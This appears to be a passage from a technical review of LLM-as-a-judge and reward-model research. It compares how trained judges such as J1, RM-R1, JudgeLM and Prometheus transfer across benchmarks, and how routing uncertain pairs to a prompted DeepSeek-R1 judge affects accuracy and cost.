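J1, RM-R1 and RightDiff are all still given instructions when they judge. None of the three papers tests, in its main results, whether rewording those instructions changes a trained judge's verdicts, so it is unclear whether this kind of training makes a judge more stable under rewording.

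The closest experiment is in the J1 paper, where the researchers trained one 8B model with a prompt to think before giving a verdict and another with a prompt to plan the evaluation first. The first did better on RM-Bench (73.4% versus 71.8%) and the second on JudgeBench (44.3% versus 42.0%). The researchers conclude that J1 is robust to the choice of prompt. But each model could adapt to its prompt during training, which a judge can't do when a user rewords the instructions afterward.

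Differences of this size may also be due to chance. Whitehouse and colleagues compared a reward of 0 for a wrong verdict with a reward of −1. If they used the GRPO formula above and every verdict was either right or wrong, the two schemes would have given identical advantages. Yet the RM-Bench scores differed by 2.6 points, more than the difference between the two prompts.

A proper test would apply the method that Bellibatlu and colleagues used on prompted judges to the same model before and after training.

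### Fine-tuned judges on one another's tests

A judge that ignores its instructions can also give stable verdicts when they are reworded. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) found signs of this in an earlier generation of trained judges.

The table shows how four open judges did on one another's test sets. The judges learned by imitating verdicts from people or GPT models, without reinforcement learning. Scores are accuracy in percent for the first three tests and correlation with the labels for the fourth. People labelled the PandaLM and Auto-J tests, and GPT-4 labelled the other two.

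| Judge | What it was trained to do | JudgeLM's test | PandaLM's test | Auto-J's test | Prometheus's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM 7B | Score two answers together | 82.4 | 68.2 | 45.3 | 0.40 |
| PandaLM 7B | Choose between two answers | 66.4 | 69.0 | 40.0 | 0.42 |
| Auto-J 13B | Choose between two, or score one | 77.8 | 72.2 | 53.6 | 0.61 |
| Prometheus 13B | Score one answer | 24.6 | 29.0 | 16.2 | 0.86 |
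| GPT-4 | Prompted only | 84.2 | 75.8 | 56.9 | 0.74 |

Prometheus, which had only scored single answers before, failed when it had to choose between two. Much of this failure was due to the format. Its accuracy rose to 54.2%, 45.3% and 47.8% when it scored the two answers separately and the researchers compared the scores. Auto-J did transfer to another judge's test, beating PandaLM on PandaLM's own.

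On LLMBar, a benchmark in which the worse answer often looks better because it is longer or more fluent, the trained judges did much worse than guessing. They scored 17% to 23% on one of its sets, while GPT-4 scored 64%. Huang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning had turned the judges into classifiers for one task. As further evidence, they trained a classifier about a twentieth the size of a 7B judge on the judges' training data, and it did nearly as well as the judges on three of the four tests.

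The judges responded weakly to new instructions. Auto-J was 87.4% accurate at detecting toxic content with a prompt written for that task, and 87.7% with its usual general prompt. On a safety test, however, a specific prompt raised its accuracy from 71.8% to 86.9%, so the researchers go too far when they infer that Auto-J had lost the ability to follow instructions. JudgeLM and PandaLM both kept their usual format when told to reason before the verdict.

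Adding two to four worked examples cut JudgeLM's accuracy from 82.4% to 68.6% on its own test and from 68.2% to 41.1% on PandaLM's. In Huang and colleagues' results, examples also cut GPT-4's accuracy on PandaLM's test from 75.8% to 64.9%, which contradicts their claim that proprietary models, unlike JudgeLM, benefited from both examples and reasoning.

### Whether newer judges transfer better

*RM-R1* replicates part of this result and contradicts another part. Chen, Li and colleagues trained two versions of the same 32B model on the same data, one to give only the verdict and the other to reason first. The table also includes GPT-4o as a prompted judge.

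| Judge | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 86.7 | 72.5 | 73.8 |
| Trained to give only the verdict | 90.9 | 75.4 | 65.9 |
| Trained to reason first (RM-R1) | 91.4 | 79.1 | 73.0 |

The verdict-only model shows the old pattern. It beat GPT-4o by 4 points on RewardBench and lost to it by 8 on RMB. Training on the full data instead of about 9,000 examples didn't help, as its RMB score fell from 66.9% to 65.9%. The model that learned to reason was almost level with GPT-4o on RMB and ahead on the other two benchmarks. (GPT-4o may have an advantage on RMB, since the ratings came from GPT-4.)

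J1 is further evidence that training can transfer. The 70B version beat the Llama model it started from on all six benchmarks tested, although its training pairs came only from chat requests and maths problems. But the gains were mostly in judging correctness. Training raised accuracy on PPE Correctness from 65.7% to 72.9%, while agreement with chatbot users' votes rose only from 65.9% to 66.3%.

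Prompted DeepSeek-R1 matched 68.0% of those votes and beat J1 on every benchmark except RewardBench. J1's RewardBench score is probably a little too high, because Whitehouse and colleagues used that benchmark to choose which version of their model to keep. Their claim that J1 is better than DeepSeek-R1 on tasks without a checkable answer isn't true for these votes.

These results suggest that learning to reason reduces the transfer problem that Huang and colleagues found, but they don't show that it eliminates the problem. J1 and RM-R1 were tested on new questions in a familiar format. Their main results don't include a test like the one Prometheus failed, in which a judge trained to give one kind of verdict has to give another.

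### Sending doubtful pairs to a prompted judge

Huang and colleagues also proposed combining a trained judge with GPT-4. The trained judge assessed every item, and GPT-4 reassessed the half on which the trained judge was least confident. They measured confidence by how widely the trained judge spread its probability over possible next words, compared with the model it was built from. Across four tests, this raised JudgeLM's average accuracy from 69.7% to 77.5%, with half as many GPT-4 calls as using GPT-4 alone, which averaged 78.9%.

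Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, trained an 8B Llama reward model on 6,766 pairs from HelpSteer2 and used DeepSeek-R1 as the prompted judge. The reward model transferred poorly, matching 79.3% of held-out HelpSteer2 labels but scoring only 68.0% on RM-Bench, where DeepSeek-R1 scored 88.1%.

The reward model takes both answers as input and gives one number for the difference between them. Xu and colleagues chose this design because only the differences between a scalar model's scores matter. Two scalar models can therefore give the same answers different scores even when there is no real doubt about which answer is better.

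A reward model can be unsure because the answers are about equally good, or because it has learned from few pairs like this one. A stronger judge can help much more with the second problem, so the method measures how unfamiliar a pair is:

$u = \sqrt{1 + \lambda\,\phi^\top \Sigma\,\phi}$.

Here $\phi$ is a list of numbers that describes the pair, calculated from the reward model's internal state, and $\lambda$ is a constant. The matrix $\Sigma$, calculated from the training pairs, makes the second term small when many of them resemble the new pair.

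In a simplified case, $\phi$ and $\Sigma$ are single numbers, and $\phi$, $\lambda$ and the starting value of $\Sigma$ are all 1. With no similar training pairs, $u$ is $\sqrt{2}$, or 1.41. Each similar pair on which the model is evenly split adds 0.25 to $1/\Sigma$, so 100 of them reduce $\Sigma$ to 1/26 and $u$ to 1.02. The reward model decides pairs with a $u$ below a chosen threshold, and the judge decides the rest.

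The researchers compared this with sending the same number of random pairs. The times are for sending the doubtful ones.

| Benchmark | Share sent to the judge | Accuracy, doubtful pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0% | 87.3% | 87.3% | 107 s |
| | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% | 245 s |
| | 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% | 540 s |
| | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 609 s |
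| | 100% | 92.3% | 92.3% | 1,113 s |
| RM-Bench | 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% | 518 s |
| | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% | 1,113 s |
| | 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% | 2,200 s |
| | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% | 3,007 s |
| | 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% | 5,642 s |

Sending 42.5% of the RewardBench pairs to the judge achieved 86% of the gain from sending all of them. On RM-Bench, sending 44.1% achieved 69% of the gain. Sending only some pairs saves money and time, but sending all of them was most accurate on both benchmarks.

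The gain is the share of pairs sent, multiplied by the judge's lead over the reward model on those pairs. On RM-Bench, a gain of 13.9 points from 44.1% of the pairs implies a lead of about 32 points. DeepSeek-R1's lead over all the pairs was only 20 points, so the measure of doubt did find pairs on which the reward model was unusually weak. (This is approximate, because the benchmark's average gives each category equal weight.)

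The judge also took longer on doubtful pairs, so counting calls slightly overstates the method's advantage. Sending 44.1% of the RM-Bench pairs to the judge took 53% of the time needed to send them all. Random selection would have reached an accuracy of about 78.5% in the same running time, estimated by interpolation, which cuts the method's lead from 4.8 points to about 3.4. The times also depend on the service that hosted DeepSeek-R1, which handled 200 requests a minute.

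Xu and colleagues then used the combined system to train a chat model. With 18.3% of the comparisons sent to the judge, the chat model won 29.8% of its matches on Arena Hard. It won 28.1% with the reward model alone and 28.5% when a similar number of randomly chosen comparisons went to the judge.

Routing helps only if the judge is better than the reward model on the pairs it receives. DeepSeek-R1 was far better than the reward model on RM-Bench, but it may not be on questions of taste. It matched fewer of the chatbot users' votes than the main Skywork-Reward-V2 model did, though the two papers may have used different selections of votes. A developer can check by labelling a sample of doubtful pairs and running both models on them. Xu and colleagues suggest that people could also judge the most doubtful pairs, with their labels added to the reward model's training data.
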